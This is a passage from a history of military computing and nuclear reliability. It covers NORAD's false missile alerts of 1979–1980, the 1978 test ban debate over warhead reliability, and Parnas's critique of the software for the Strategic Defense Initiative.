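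Bradley could not get his agency to act, so he bypassed his superiors and went to the White House. He told Colonel Robert Rosenberg of the National Security Council about the system's flaws. Rosenberg expressed concern and asked him to describe them in writing, which Bradley did in a two-page letter dated April 29, 1977. Two months later the agency fired him for "inefficiency, resistance to competent authority, and making false and misleading statements" about the network.

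On July 18 the Joint Chiefs approved the network for operational use, before the report on its failures in Prime Target 77 came out. The agency's own engineers then found software errors that cut off users and lost their data, emergency patches that contained further errors, and message-handling computers that went down in electrical storms. If a site's computer failed, the site had no other way onto the network.

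These findings support Bradley's account of the network, but he still lost his job. He sued his former superiors, a government contractor, and the contractor's employees. He lost in the trial court, and the Fourth Circuit affirmed the judgment on March 13, 1981 (*Bradley v. Computer Sciences Corporation*, in Justia's *1981 Fourth Circuit US Court of Appeals Case Law*).

Pearson suggests several reasons why officials continued. They may not have known how bad the results were, and some had tied their careers to the project. Many also believed that the military should develop command systems step by step and fix faults along the way, so they did not see a prototype that failed most of the time as a reason to stop. That approach is reasonable for a laboratory project, but the Joint Chiefs were approving the network for operations without having changed its hardware or software.

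Bradley's letter did not change the decision. After his dismissal, he gave interviews that led to critical articles and then to a congressional request for a full GAO investigation. He had more influence through reporters than through the White House, where someone had listened to him but no one had backed him.

### The warnings of 1978

In September 1978, GAO auditors blamed delays in NORAD's 427M computer project on scattered management and on the standard computers, which had too little capacity. They recommended that the Air Force replace the whole system and that the Joint Chiefs exempt NORAD from using standard computers.

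GAO also wanted a better power supply. When commercial power failed, the warning computers stopped working until a second source came on, usually five or six minutes later, and a submarine-launched missile might land in less time. Bowsher (1985), who headed GAO, gave Congress the five-to-six-minute figure in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

In October 1978 a team working for President Carter's Reorganization Project concluded that old computing equipment and a shortage of skilled people across the military had left it operationally vulnerable. Officers had little reason to specialize in computing. One admiral said that a man could make a Navy career under the water, on the water or in the air, but he would wonder about an officer who wanted to make one in computers. The team proposed a central office under the Secretary of Defense to control all defense computing, and noted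 that the Pentagon had largely ignored similar advice in 1970 and 1975. The services had already started smaller reforms, but none gave anyone central control.

The network that Bradley had criticized was soon used in a real emergency. On November 18, 1978, members of the People's Temple, an American religious group that had settled at Jonestown in Guyana, killed Congressman Leo Ryan. More than 900 people in the settlement then died, most of them by cyanide. The Joint Chiefs considered sending troops and used the network to confer with Readiness Command about aircraft and medical help. A thunderstorm in Florida briefly cut power to the computer there. When the power returned, the computer still listed the Joint Chiefs' team as signed on and would not let it sign on again. More than an hour passed before technicians got the team back on by giving it a new code name. Readiness Command eventually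 told its staff to stop using the network for conferences.

Pentagon officials answered that the network's 12 sites had been available, on average, 95.5 percent of the time during the crisis. But a site could be running while its users were locked out of the conference, so the figure was a poor measure of how well the network served the Joint Chiefs. GAO later linked the problems at Jonestown, and those in Nifty Nugget, a military exercise that fall, to the computers' small memory and batch software.

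### Accepting the system

The Air Force accepted the 427M system in September 1979. The system had not reached the usual standard, "initial operational capability", so NORAD adopted a new one, "equivalent operational capability". Pearson writes that many people took the phrase to mean that the new computers did no more for their users than the 1960s machines they replaced.

GAO estimated that a typical upgrade took 64 months and that the 427M would take 155 if it met its schedule at the time. Buying the equipment had taken the normal 34 months, so all of the delay came from getting it to work. The program was also $80 million to $100 million over budget. Before the alerts began, officials followed one piece of GAO's advice by having NORAD take over all the remaining contracts the month the Air Force accepted the system.

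They had also rejected a proposal for a separate computer to test software, which turned out to matter more. NORAD's staff had recommended it because they recognized the danger of developing and testing software on the computers that handled live warnings, but they could not get the money.

### November 9, 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD was running software that simulated a Soviet missile attack, and the simulated data showed up as a mass attack on live warning displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. Some of the missiles seemed to come from submarines off the West Coast, and the first would have landed in about five minutes.

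The officers quickly moved from a missile display conference to a threat assessment conference. NORAD contacted the sensor sites, none of which had detected a launch. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, SAC told B-52 crews to stand by, and Minuteman missile crews went on a low level of alert. Air traffic controllers told airliners to be ready to land. The aircraft from which the President would command a nuclear war left Andrews Air Force Base without him. NORAD's technicians were certain of the error only about a minute after the first imaginary warhead was due to explode. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the alert was very likely false.

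Newspapers reported, and Pearson repeats, that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive calls this account a distortion. Nobody could explain how the test data had crossed into the live displays, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. In March 1980 he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Even if better training prevented technicians from loading the wrong tape, an unexplained fault could recur for as long as anybody ran simulated attacks on the live machines.

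The alert also damaged relations with Moscow. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and the United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, who advised the Secretary of State on Soviet affairs, thought Brezhnev had reason to worry. He wrote in an internal memorandum that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

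Five weeks after the alert, GAO finished the investigation that had grown out of Bradley's interviews. It found that nobody was in charge of the standard computers and urged Congress to consider withholding money from the program. The Joint Chiefs had denied the auditors full access, and the auditors received only about two-thirds of the information they requested. GAO later reported that even Honeywell generally agreed with the findings. In the Pentagon's more defensive response, General Hillman Dickinson, who directed command systems for the Joint Chiefs, granted that improvements were necessary but said no command would give up the computers.

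### June 3 and 6, 1980

NORAD constantly sent routine messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same form as attack warnings, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. Around 2:30 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a faulty part in one of the communications computers began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so the line checks turned into reports of incoming missiles.

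SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, two more. The duty officers checked the data coming directly from the sensors and saw no launches. The controller still ordered bomber and tanker crews to start their engines and sent alert messages to missile and submarine crews. Then the missiles disappeared from the display. NORAD said by telephone that it had neither detected nor reported an attack.

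Within minutes SAC's display showed two land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's showed two more from submarines. All the command posts should have seen the same attack, so the mismatch pointed to a computer fault. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to let NORAD's commander tell everyone at once that there was no threat. But the conference triggered preplanned actions. Although officers had already judged the warning false, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off from Hawaii and stayed up for several hours.

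NORAD kept the equipment in the same configuration, hoping the error would recur. It did on June 6, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Engineers attributed the fault to a 46-cent integrated circuit, but this was not certain. In July Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark next to the sentence.

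The design of the messages was at least as important as the cheap chip that became the best-known part of the story. Chips often fail, but this one could cause a false warning of a missile attack only because NORAD tested its lines with blank attack warnings and no program checked that outgoing messages matched the incoming data.

A well-known story may also belong to this alert. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, recounted that a military aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. The aide called back to raise the figure to 2,200, then called a third time, a minute before Brzezinski meant to call the President, to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 9, but the hour and the figure of 2,200 fit June 3 better, since a misplaced 2 could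 turn 000 into 200. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and his account may combine the two events.

### Had anyone predicted these failures?

GAO's 1981 study attributed the alerts to faulty procedures and too few software checks. Its auditors had warned for years about capacity and management, but those problems do not directly explain why test data reached a live display or why a chip failed. Pearson draws a closer connection, noting that NORAD had to add communications equipment because its standard Honeywell computers could not cope, and that each addition made the system less reliable. The failed chip was in a Data General communications device at NORAD, but Pearson does not establish that NORAD bought the device because of the Honeywells' shortcomings.

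Officials had refused to fund a separate test computer, which would probably have prevented the alert of November 9. Of the earlier warnings, the proposal for this computer most closely matched a later failure, and in this history it counts as adopted after an accident. None of the earlier warnings concerned the format of the line checks, the design fault that came to light only when it caused the June alerts.

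### What the alerts changed

After the November 9 false alert, NORAD built a separate test center in Colorado Springs for $16 million. The Pentagon approved the purchase in two months, although approval could take up to 18. The center was working within a year. Programmers could then test new software under heavy load without touching the live system. They still could not test it in a real attack, a limit that critics of missile defense software raised again in the 1980s.

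NORAD made three more changes after the June alerts:

- New programs followed each message through the system to make sure that the output matched the input.
- A new display showed NORAD's own staff what the other command posts were receiving, and the commander had to release every warning.
- Line checks now used an ordinary communications test pattern in place of a blank attack warning.

SAC also told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before sending crews to their aircraft.

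Congress argued over who was to blame. In October 1980 Senators Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that people in the system had caught the errors and that the total system had, in a real sense, "worked properly". They criticized the Air Force for dividing responsibility for missile warning among several commands, and complained that the Brooks Act, a 1965 law on government computer purchases, could stretch an upgrade to seven years. Representative Jack Brooks, the law's namesake, then asked GAO whether the law had contributed to the failures. GAO found no connection. Brooks had an obvious interest in that answer, but the schedule supports it, because the purchase itself had not run late.

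In August 1981 the Joint Chiefs exempted the warning system from the requirement to use standard computers. GAO had recommended this three years earlier, though it wanted NORAD's new computers to still be able to exchange data with those used elsewhere.

### What GAO found in 1985

On September 26, 1985, Bowsher told a House subcommittee that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in the earlier alerts. NORAD had fixed the faults that caused them, but false reports had not stopped. It now had backup equipment that could bypass the whole 427M system if the message computers failed, and a continuous power supply was due for completion that November.

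The standard Honeywell computers were also still running four years after NORAD had won its exemption. Components were wearing out, and the software's structure made it very difficult to change. In 1982 the Defense Department had told Congress that it would replace the computers by 1987, but by 1985 the date had slipped to 1992 at the earliest.

Bowsher also reported that the three command posts outside NORAD used different hardware and software, which did not process data in the same way. Two posts could receive identical information and reach different assessments. The Air Force had recognized this in 1980, but about half the differences remained. In June 1980, disagreement between the displays had helped officers recognize a false alert. If the displays could also disagree during a real attack, disagreement would be harder to interpret.

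### Launching on warning

These repairs made false alerts less likely or easier to recognize, but they did not settle how much a President should risk on a warning. Launching on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands, so that the enemy cannot destroy them in their silos. Garwin and his opponents had already argued over this option for Minuteman during the Safeguard debate.

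In the late 1970s, war planners made "launch under attack" an established option. Blair, the former Minuteman launch officer, later argued that this weakened the important safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

Brown defended the system by arguing that people would always judge the computers' data. He warned Carter that another malfunction might someday cause another false alert, but said there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". The record gives him some support, since in every alert officers checked the sensors and stopped well short of a launch.

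But how readily officers doubt a warning depends on how likely they think an attack is. GAO listed five threat assessment conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, or about one every 110 days, and none involved an attack on the United States. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a surprise attack on a quiet day is 1 in 100,000, and that a real attack would always lead to such a conference. Then the chance that any given conference concerns a real attack is about

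(1/100,000) ÷ (1/110) ≈ 1 in 900.

Officers would be right to look for a computer fault first. But in a severe crisis they might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 a day. By the same calculation, an alert would then be about as likely to be real as false before anyone had checked the sensors. Officers would have much more reason to believe an alert, even though the computers were no less reliable.

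Scott Sagan made a similar objection to Brown's confidence, pointing out that the alerts might have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a period of high tension. He also thought that by blaming a chip or a wrong tape, officials avoided asking what was wrong with the design of the command system. The human safeguards in question were also only those on the American side. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might react to American bombers starting their engines and set off a chain reaction, a defense official could only say he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as America's.

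The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system that relied much less on people. If it lost contact with the country's leaders and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to missiles in their silos. Perimeter reduced the pressure on the leaders to launch on a warning, because the country could retaliate even if they were dead, but it left the decision to those few officers and a largely automatic process.

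When the National Security Archive published the alert records in 2012, long after NORAD's repairs, US Minuteman missiles were still ready to launch almost at once. Opponents of this policy were still citing the false alerts as a reason to take the missiles off high alert.

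## Stockpile reliability and the nuclear test ban, 1978–1999

In mid-1978 the directors of the two laboratories that designed U.S. nuclear warheads, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore, told President Carter that he could not count on the warheads to explode if he gave up nuclear testing. Carter was then negotiating a comprehensive test ban with the Soviet Union and Britain, which would end all nuclear explosions, including those underground. Energy Secretary James Schlesinger had arranged the meeting, which lasted almost two hours. Agnew gave no date when he described it to the interviewer Barb Mulkin in *The View from San Diego*, but historians usually place it in June.

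On August 15 three other experts with comparable credentials wrote to Carter with the opposite advice. Norris Bradbury had directed Los Alamos for 25 years before Agnew, J. Carson Mark had led its theoretical division, and Richard Garwin had advised the government on weapons since the 1950s. They argued that the laboratories had nearly always kept weapons in working order by taking them apart, inspecting them and testing the parts without a nuclear explosion, and that under a ban they could continue to do this and rebuild worn weapons to the original specifications. The Congressional Record printed the letter the next day, according to Garwin's list of publications at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

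### How a warhead can go bad

Most modern warheads explode in two stages. In the primary, high explosive squeezes a plutonium core, and a little tritium and deuterium gas boosts the fission. Energy from the primary then compresses and ignites the secondary, which supplies most of the yield. A slightly weak primary does little harm if it still delivers the minimum energy the secondary needs, but if it falls just short, the warhead may produce only a small fraction of its intended yield. Engineers therefore cannot judge a defect by its size alone.

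Some aging is predictable. Tritium has a half-life of about 12.3 years, so a sealed supply loses about a quarter in five years, and technicians replace the gas on a schedule. It is harder to predict how explosives will break down, or how gases given off by plastics will corrode nearby metals.

Repairs carry their own risk, because a rebuilt warhead may differ from the one that designers tested. During the testing moratorium of 1958–1961, Los Alamos put a safer explosive into the W52, the warhead for the Army's Sergeant missile. Its designers expected the change to be harmless, but a test in 1963 showed that the warhead would barely have worked. Either side in the 1978 test ban debate could have cited another warhead, the W68 for Poseidon submarine missiles. Inspectors did not need a nuclear test to find that its explosive was decomposing, but after workers rebuilt thousands of W68s with another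 explosive, the laboratory that designed it exploded one to check the result.

Nuclear tests were useful because a single explosion could expose a mistake that nobody had suspected, but they never measured reliability statistically. By the calculation at the start of this history, showing that one type of warhead works 99 times in 100 would take 299 explosions without a failure. The United States conducted about 480 underground tests of all kinds between 1963 and early 1977. Jeremy Stone, who directed the Federation of American Scientists and supported the ban, learned from his sources that the laboratories had never picked weapons at random from the stockpile and exploded them.

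### What Carter changed

Carter first sought a treaty with no time limit, and by the end of 1977 the negotiators had agreed on 90 to 95 percent of the text, according to Leonard's *Comprehensive Contradiction* (2012). The Joint Chiefs of Staff had been opposed since March 1977, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980).

On May 2, 1978, before the laboratory directors had gone to the White House themselves, General David Jones, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs, cited their opinion at a meeting there of Carter's senior advisers. He acknowledged that the directors had been judging a permanent treaty. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs said it could support a treaty of fixed length, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee*. On May 20 Carter cut the proposed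 duration to five years.

Schlesinger, the Joint Chiefs and the laboratory directors complained that Carter had made this decision without them. Schlesinger wanted the treaty to permit explosions of up to several kilotons. At a meeting on July 6 his assistant secretary, Donald Kerr, said that the Energy Department could vouch for continuing reliability only with tests of 3 to 5 kilotons, but that three years without them would be a reasonable compromise. Within days Carter accepted the three years and refused the kiloton tests. *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC*, which Brzezinski drew up and Carter marked "ok," allowed only experiments with a yield below 100 pounds of explosive. It also committed Carter to telling the Senate that he intended to resume testing after three years unless studies and a program to maintain the stockpile made this unnecessary.

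Defense Secretary Harold Brown had explained in May that such a declaration was meant to put the burden of proof on people who wanted to extend the treaty, instead of on those who wanted to test again.

The draft gives "maintaining confidence in safety and reliability" as the reason for the short treaty, so the warning had influence by the standard used in this history. Agnew claimed a larger effect, telling Mulkin that he and Batzel had "turned Carter around" and kept him from introducing the ban. But if the meeting took place in June, its usual date, Carter had already given up the permanent treaty. He also did not give up the ban afterward. According to Burr's *The Test Ban Challenge* (2010), Carter was still inclined in September to conclude a three-year treaty alongside the SALT II agreement on long-range missiles and bombers.

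Concern about SALT II probably delayed the test ban more than the warning did. Both treaties would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. In July Carter's political advisers told him that a debate on the test ban, with his own officials divided, would damage SALT II. He noted that SALT was more important and that the test ban would not go to the Senate first "under any circumstances". His chief negotiator, Paul Warnke, thought a deal was within reach that September, but Brown, Schlesinger and Brzezinski worried that finishing it would start the fight in Congress early. Kincade, in *Banning nuclear tests*, also blamed doubts about ratification and vigorous lobbying. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, neither treaty had a chance of Senate approval.

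The warning mattered partly because it gave other opponents of the ban a technical reason to object. The Joint Chiefs already distrusted the means of detecting Soviet cheating, and senators who disliked arms control could cite the laboratories. There is some evidence that the laboratories also hardened the Chiefs' position. Stone got the impression from Michael May, a former Livermore director, that the Chiefs were ready to accept a ban and Livermore had felt obliged to tell them it would resist one. That seems to conflict with the Chiefs' objection of March 1977, unless they had softened their position in between.

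### What the directors believed

On April 19, 1978, Agnew wrote to Representative Jack Kemp that he expected the laboratories could preserve the existing stockpile for ten years or more without nuclear explosions, provided they had plenty of money, all the materials they needed and good enough tests of other kinds. He considered preserving the country's ability to design new weapons the most significant reason to keep testing. Stone published both statements that June.

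Agnew could have been sincere in opposing a permanent ban, since he expected trouble after ten years and his conditions included money that nobody had promised the laboratories. But reliability was a poor reason to oppose the five-year treaty that Carter proposed a month after the letter, because Agnew's own estimate was twice as long. The State Department's 1977 *Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group on Nuclear Testing* reported general agreement that any loss of reliability would be slight for up to five years. Kerr himself told Congress in August that major problems were unlikely within three years.

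The cut from five years to three therefore had little to do with aging warheads. Officials also worried that designers would leave a laboratory with nothing to test, and Brown had mentioned the problem of retaining them. Losing them would have done real harm, since according to the same study it took well over a year to conduct a significant development test after the moratorium ended in 1961. It would also have hurt the laboratories themselves. Agnew told Mulkin that laboratory directors had credibility because people knew they had nothing personal to gain. His laboratory, however, employed about 6,000 people in a town of 20,000.

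Secretary of State Cyrus Vance asked Carter why, if explosive tests were so critical to reliability, the laboratories had not been testing stockpiled weapons routinely. He added that no certified weapon had ever failed to explode. This second point was weaker, because the laboratories had seldom exploded a weapon from the stockpile. According to the 1977 study, such tests had been rare because new designs replaced old ones so quickly that few warheads grew old enough to need them. If a ban stopped new designs, warheads would have to last much longer than any had before.

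### One set of defects, two readings

In a 1983 report, J. W. Rosengren, a defense consultant, used the history of defective warheads to argue against a nuclear freeze. He described weapons, including the W52 and W68, that had needed nuclear tests after they entered service. Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, evaluated the report and then replied to Rosengren's defense of it.

Members of Congress wanted to know who was right, and in October 1987 Livermore produced two reports that disagreed. In *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, laboratory managers Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) counted the designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958. About a third had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve a problem, and in three-quarters of those cases, or roughly one design in four overall, only the tests had revealed the problem.

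Kidder argued in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987) that most of these faults arose because the laboratories had rushed many of the weapons into service around the moratorium of 1958–1961 without testing them thoroughly. He thought the designs still in the stockpile in 1987 had been tested far better and were robust enough for the laboratories to rebuild them without nuclear tests.

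The two sides agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about whether past faults were a guide to future ones. If the faults came from deploying untested designs, the remedy was to stop deploying them, and a ban that froze the designs would help. If they came from gaps in the designers' understanding, weapons that everyone trusted could have similar faults. Kidder had an effective answer to the second possibility. In *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans* he concluded that if the stockpile did contain poorly tested weapons, somebody should identify and correct them. The government could do that before signing a treaty.

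The managers' figure of three-quarters covers only problems serious enough to lead to a nuclear test. It leaves out all the defects that inspectors found and repaired without one, so it cannot show what share of all defects would go unnoticed under a ban. But no count of past repairs could refute the managers' point that a fault only a nuclear explosion can reveal will stay hidden once testing stops.

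Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel, who supported tighter limits on testing, proposed in *A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible* (1987) to cap most tests at 1 kiloton but allow an average of one a year of up to 15 kilotons to check reliability. Kidder preferred to keep the weapons working without test explosions, and in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons during a test ban* he asked for funds earmarked for this.

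### The testing halt and the Senate vote

The United States conducted its last explosive nuclear test on September 23, 1992. Congress then suspended testing for nine months and allowed at most 15 more tests, for safety and reliability, before a permanent end in 1996. President Clinton extended the suspension in 1993, and the laboratories conducted none of the 15.

In their place, the Energy Department built up what it called stockpile stewardship. Technicians take apart some weapons of each type every year. Scientists use X-rays to film mock cores as explosives crush them, subject small samples of plutonium to shocks without starting a chain reaction, and simulate whole explosions on supercomputers. They check these simulations against the records of more than 1,000 earlier American tests. They can then compare a warhead's margin with their uncertainty about it. Suppose a secondary needs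 7 units of energy and its primary should deliver 10, a margin of 3. If the scientists could be wrong by 1 unit, the margin is three times their uncertainty, but if they could be wrong by 3, they would have reason to worry.

In 1997 the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigned against the laboratories' plans, estimated that the program cost $6 billion a year including waste management, compared with a Cold War average of $3.7 billion in the same dollars. The group feared that the laboratories would use the money to make untested changes, which would cause the unreliability they were warning about.

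Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. He promised to consider withdrawing if his Secretaries of Defense and Energy told him they could no longer certify an essential weapon without testing. In 1999 Republican opponents forced an early vote, and the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes for and 51 against. Approval required 67. Burr describes the laboratories' support as "lukewarm" at best, but also cites disputes over verification and the administration's failure to make its case in time. Reliability was again one of several objections, and the experts had not settled it. Five days after the vote, Garwin, Drell, Panofsky and Peurifoy were among those who signed *Remanufacture* (Cornwall, Dimatokis and colleagues, 1999), a report on rebuilding old warheads.

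### Stewardship as a test of the warning

The 1977 study reported that many weapon designers expected the country to lose nearly all confidence in its stockpile after about 20 years without testing. That point came in 2012, 20 years after the last test. Since the 1990s the laboratory directors have had to assess the weapons every year. Through 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that runs the laboratories, continued to tell Congress that the directors had found no technical need to resume explosive tests. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear weapons testing to resume, citing other countries' programs rather than faults in American warheads. Days later his energy secretary said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

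The designers' prediction about confidence was wrong. Whether the warheads would work is harder to know, because nobody has exploded one since testing stopped. The successors of Agnew and Batzel judge the warheads from calculations and inspected parts, so their reports would miss a fault that only a test could reveal. They have no obvious motive to hide doubts, because a laboratory that found a serious problem could expect more money to solve it.

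The evidence on aging has mostly been reassuring. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, reviewed the laboratories' work and found that the plutonium cores of most warheads should last at least 100 years. Burr cites a later JASON report concluding that the warheads could last for decades with proper care. In 2019 JASON was more cautious and urged the government to restore its ability to make new cores as soon as possible.

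The August 1978 letter was closer to the truth than the directors' warning, but rebuilding proved harder than the letter suggested. When the government refurbished the W76 submarine warhead in the 2000s, it had to make a classified material it had last produced in the 1980s. GAO reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had left. Los Alamos scientists eventually traced part of the trouble to an impurity in the original ingredients. Nobody had realized that the material needed this impurity, and the modern process removed it. The scientists solved the problem without a nuclear explosion, but only after delays and tens of millions of dollars in extra costs. Agnew had told Kemp in 1978 that maintaining the stockpile without tests would take ample money.

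## The software of the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983–1993

On March 23, 1983, President Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research program that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly known as Star Wars. Like Safeguard, it would depend on computers, but Safeguard mainly protected missile silos, and Reagan wanted to protect the whole country. The experts who argued over the test ban could consult records of past nuclear explosions, but nobody had ever fought the kind of battle Reagan had in mind.

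### What the software had to do

A missile is easiest to destroy in its first few minutes, while its engines burn brightly and its warheads are still aboard. It then releases about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The final phase, after they reenter the atmosphere, may last only 40 seconds. These figures come from *Summer Study 1985* (1985) by the Eastport Study Group, a panel that advised the Pentagon's Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) on computing.

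SDIO wanted at least one layer of defense for each stage of a missile's flight, and the weapons for the first stage had to be in orbit. The panel assumed that an orbiting weapon would have a range of about 2,000 kilometers, so each satellite would cover about 2.5 percent of the Earth. If the Soviet Union launched all its missiles from one place, only about 2.5 percent of the satellites could fire at them in the first minutes of flight.

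The software would have to do the usual work of missile defense computers, such as tracking missiles and telling warheads from decoys, and also coordinate weapons across all three stages and check whether each shot had hit. It would run on many computers linked by radio, some in satellites that the enemy would try to destroy.

### Parnas's argument

David Parnas, then a professor at the University of Victoria, joined the panel in May 1985. Members received $1,000 a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. He spent two weeks writing papers on the problems the software posed, concluded that nobody was going to solve them, and resigned on June 28. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays he submitted with his resignation.

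He began by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. In most traditional machines, a small change in the input causes only a small change in the result. An engineer who has tested a beam at 10 tons and at 20 can be fairly confident how it will behave at 15. But programs move among separate states, and changing one digit can send a program down a path that nobody has run.

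Programs also have an enormous number of possible states. A program that depends on only 100 yes-or-no conditions has 2^100 possible combinations, and testing a billion combinations a second would take about 40 trillion years. Computer circuits have vast numbers of states too, but manufacturers build them from many copies of small parts that they can test completely. Programs have little of this repetition.

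A later accident illustrates this lack of continuity. In 2007 six F-22 fighters were flying from Hawaii toward Japan when their computers crashed as the planes crossed the International Date Line. The pilots lost their navigation and much of their communications, and followed their refueling tankers home, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*. Programmers corrected the error within 48 hours.

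Like Daniel McCracken in 1969, Parnas thought that software becomes reliable only through repair during use. Companies release a program when new errors appear slowly enough to satisfy managers, not when they know it is correct. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile defense program could not be repaired this way, because the war would last 30 to 90 minutes and nobody could stage a realistic one beforehand.

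Programmers would also have to make assumptions about the speed, brightness and shape of enemy warheads and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle. They could not know which satellites and radio links would survive, or how many objects the computers would have to follow. Late calculations would be useless, so the programmers would have to plan for the heaviest possible load without knowing what it was.

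In Parnas's experience, programs kept working after some of the equipment failed only when engineers could predict the likely failures from past ones, the failures were rare and independent of one another, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold if an enemy attacked the satellites.

He did not expect research to remove the difficulty. Better methods, such as dividing a program into modules that hide their details from one another, reduce errors, but they depend on experience with similar systems, which nobody had. In 1977 the Navy had asked him to demonstrate these methods by rewriting the software of a military aircraft. The job was supposed to take two to four years, but the team was still working on it eight years later.

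Parnas trusted artificial intelligence, which in 1985 often meant programs built from experts' rules of thumb, even less than ordinary software, because nobody could predict when such a program would fail. The mathematical proofs of correctness he had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines. Researchers have since verified much larger programs, but his other objection applies to programs of any length. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a battle against unknown weapons.

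Parnas told reporters that he did not believe anybody would ever build the system. His essays better support a narrower claim, that even if programmers built a working defense, nobody could know beforehand that it worked. He wrote that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". Successful simulations would not change this, because the rule of three applies only to the conditions tested. The narrower claim was enough to defeat Reagan's purpose, since a country that cannot trust its defense cannot treat enemy missiles as obsolete.

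### Why he mentioned his defense work

McCracken had put two political objections to the ABM ahead of his technical one. Parnas said that he had none to add and that, unlike many academic critics of SDI, he had never opposed defense work. He had a security clearance, had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972 and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. This record showed that he knew the subject and made it harder to dismiss him as an opponent of weapons in general.

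Parnas also questioned the panel's motives. He wrote that none of its members had built battle-management software and that all of them stood to profit if the program continued. *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987) describes scientists who privately agreed that the SDI of Reagan's speech was not real and added, "but it is good for my laboratory". Parnas had expected to lose his own military contracts and was surprised that he did not. By then he no longer wanted any from the United States, and he openly criticized American military policy, which he had avoided doing in the essays.

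Parnas had also won an earlier dispute from the inside. In 1971 the Navy asked him to review a new computer, and he found the design "incredibly inept". He and scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory needed several years to convince senior officers to drop it. That dispute concerned one computer for one service, whereas SDI had the President's support, and Parnas had known its panel for only a few weeks when he left.

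### The panel's answer

Charles Seitz, a Caltech computer scientist who stayed on the panel, told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced that SDI was feasible or that it was infeasible. Others thought Parnas had judged an undeveloped idea too soon. In its December 1985 report, the panel thanked Parnas and several other experts and accepted much of his argument. It expected the software to contain errors, foresaw no breakthrough that would produce "10 million lines of error-free code", and agreed that nobody could fully test the defense short of war.

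The Eastport Study Group judged the designs it saw infeasible because the software would be too complicated to write or test. SDIO's contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an addition that would cost less than 5 percent of the total. Several had planned around a single shared picture of the whole battle, which every part of the system would have to keep up to date. The panel thought that if SDIO chose a simpler structure, programmers could write the software with technology available "within the next several years".

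The panel preferred a structure that worked like a military chain of command. Satellites within a few hundred kilometers of each other would form a battle group, combine their sensor data and choose their own targets. Each group would pass a summary upward, and commanders would keep the authority to release weapons. Satellites that chose targets independently would sometimes fire at the same missile, but the panel's preliminary simulations suggested that this would take only about 20 percent more shots than perfect coordination. SDIO could buy extra weapons and make do with much simpler software.

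A decentralized defense would also be easier to test. The United States has never fired all of its nuclear missiles at once, yet planners have confidence in them because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 trials, planners can expect about 80 percent to hit in a war. The panel argued that if battle groups were equally independent, engineers could test one and infer how well the whole defense would work.

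This was a good answer to the objection that the program would be too large to get right, but it depends on the groups failing independently. Suppose there are 100 groups, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. If the causes are separate, about 90 groups will work, and the chance that all of them fail is negligible. If every group runs the same program and the 10 percent is the chance of a fatal error in it, the entire defense has a 10 percent chance of failing. To address this, the panel proposed having different companies write different programs for the same task, but it also asked for research into whether programmers working separately make the same mistakes.

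Decentralization did not solve the problem of unknown enemy countermeasures either. A new decoy that fooled one group might well fool the rest, and no test could include a decoy that the testers had not imagined. According to Gordon, Parnas told senators in December that his criticisms also applied to decentralized designs. The panel wanted to keep one form of wide coordination, to stop too many warheads from reaching any one area, and conceded that engineers would have to rely on simulation to test it.

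### Perfect and useful defenses

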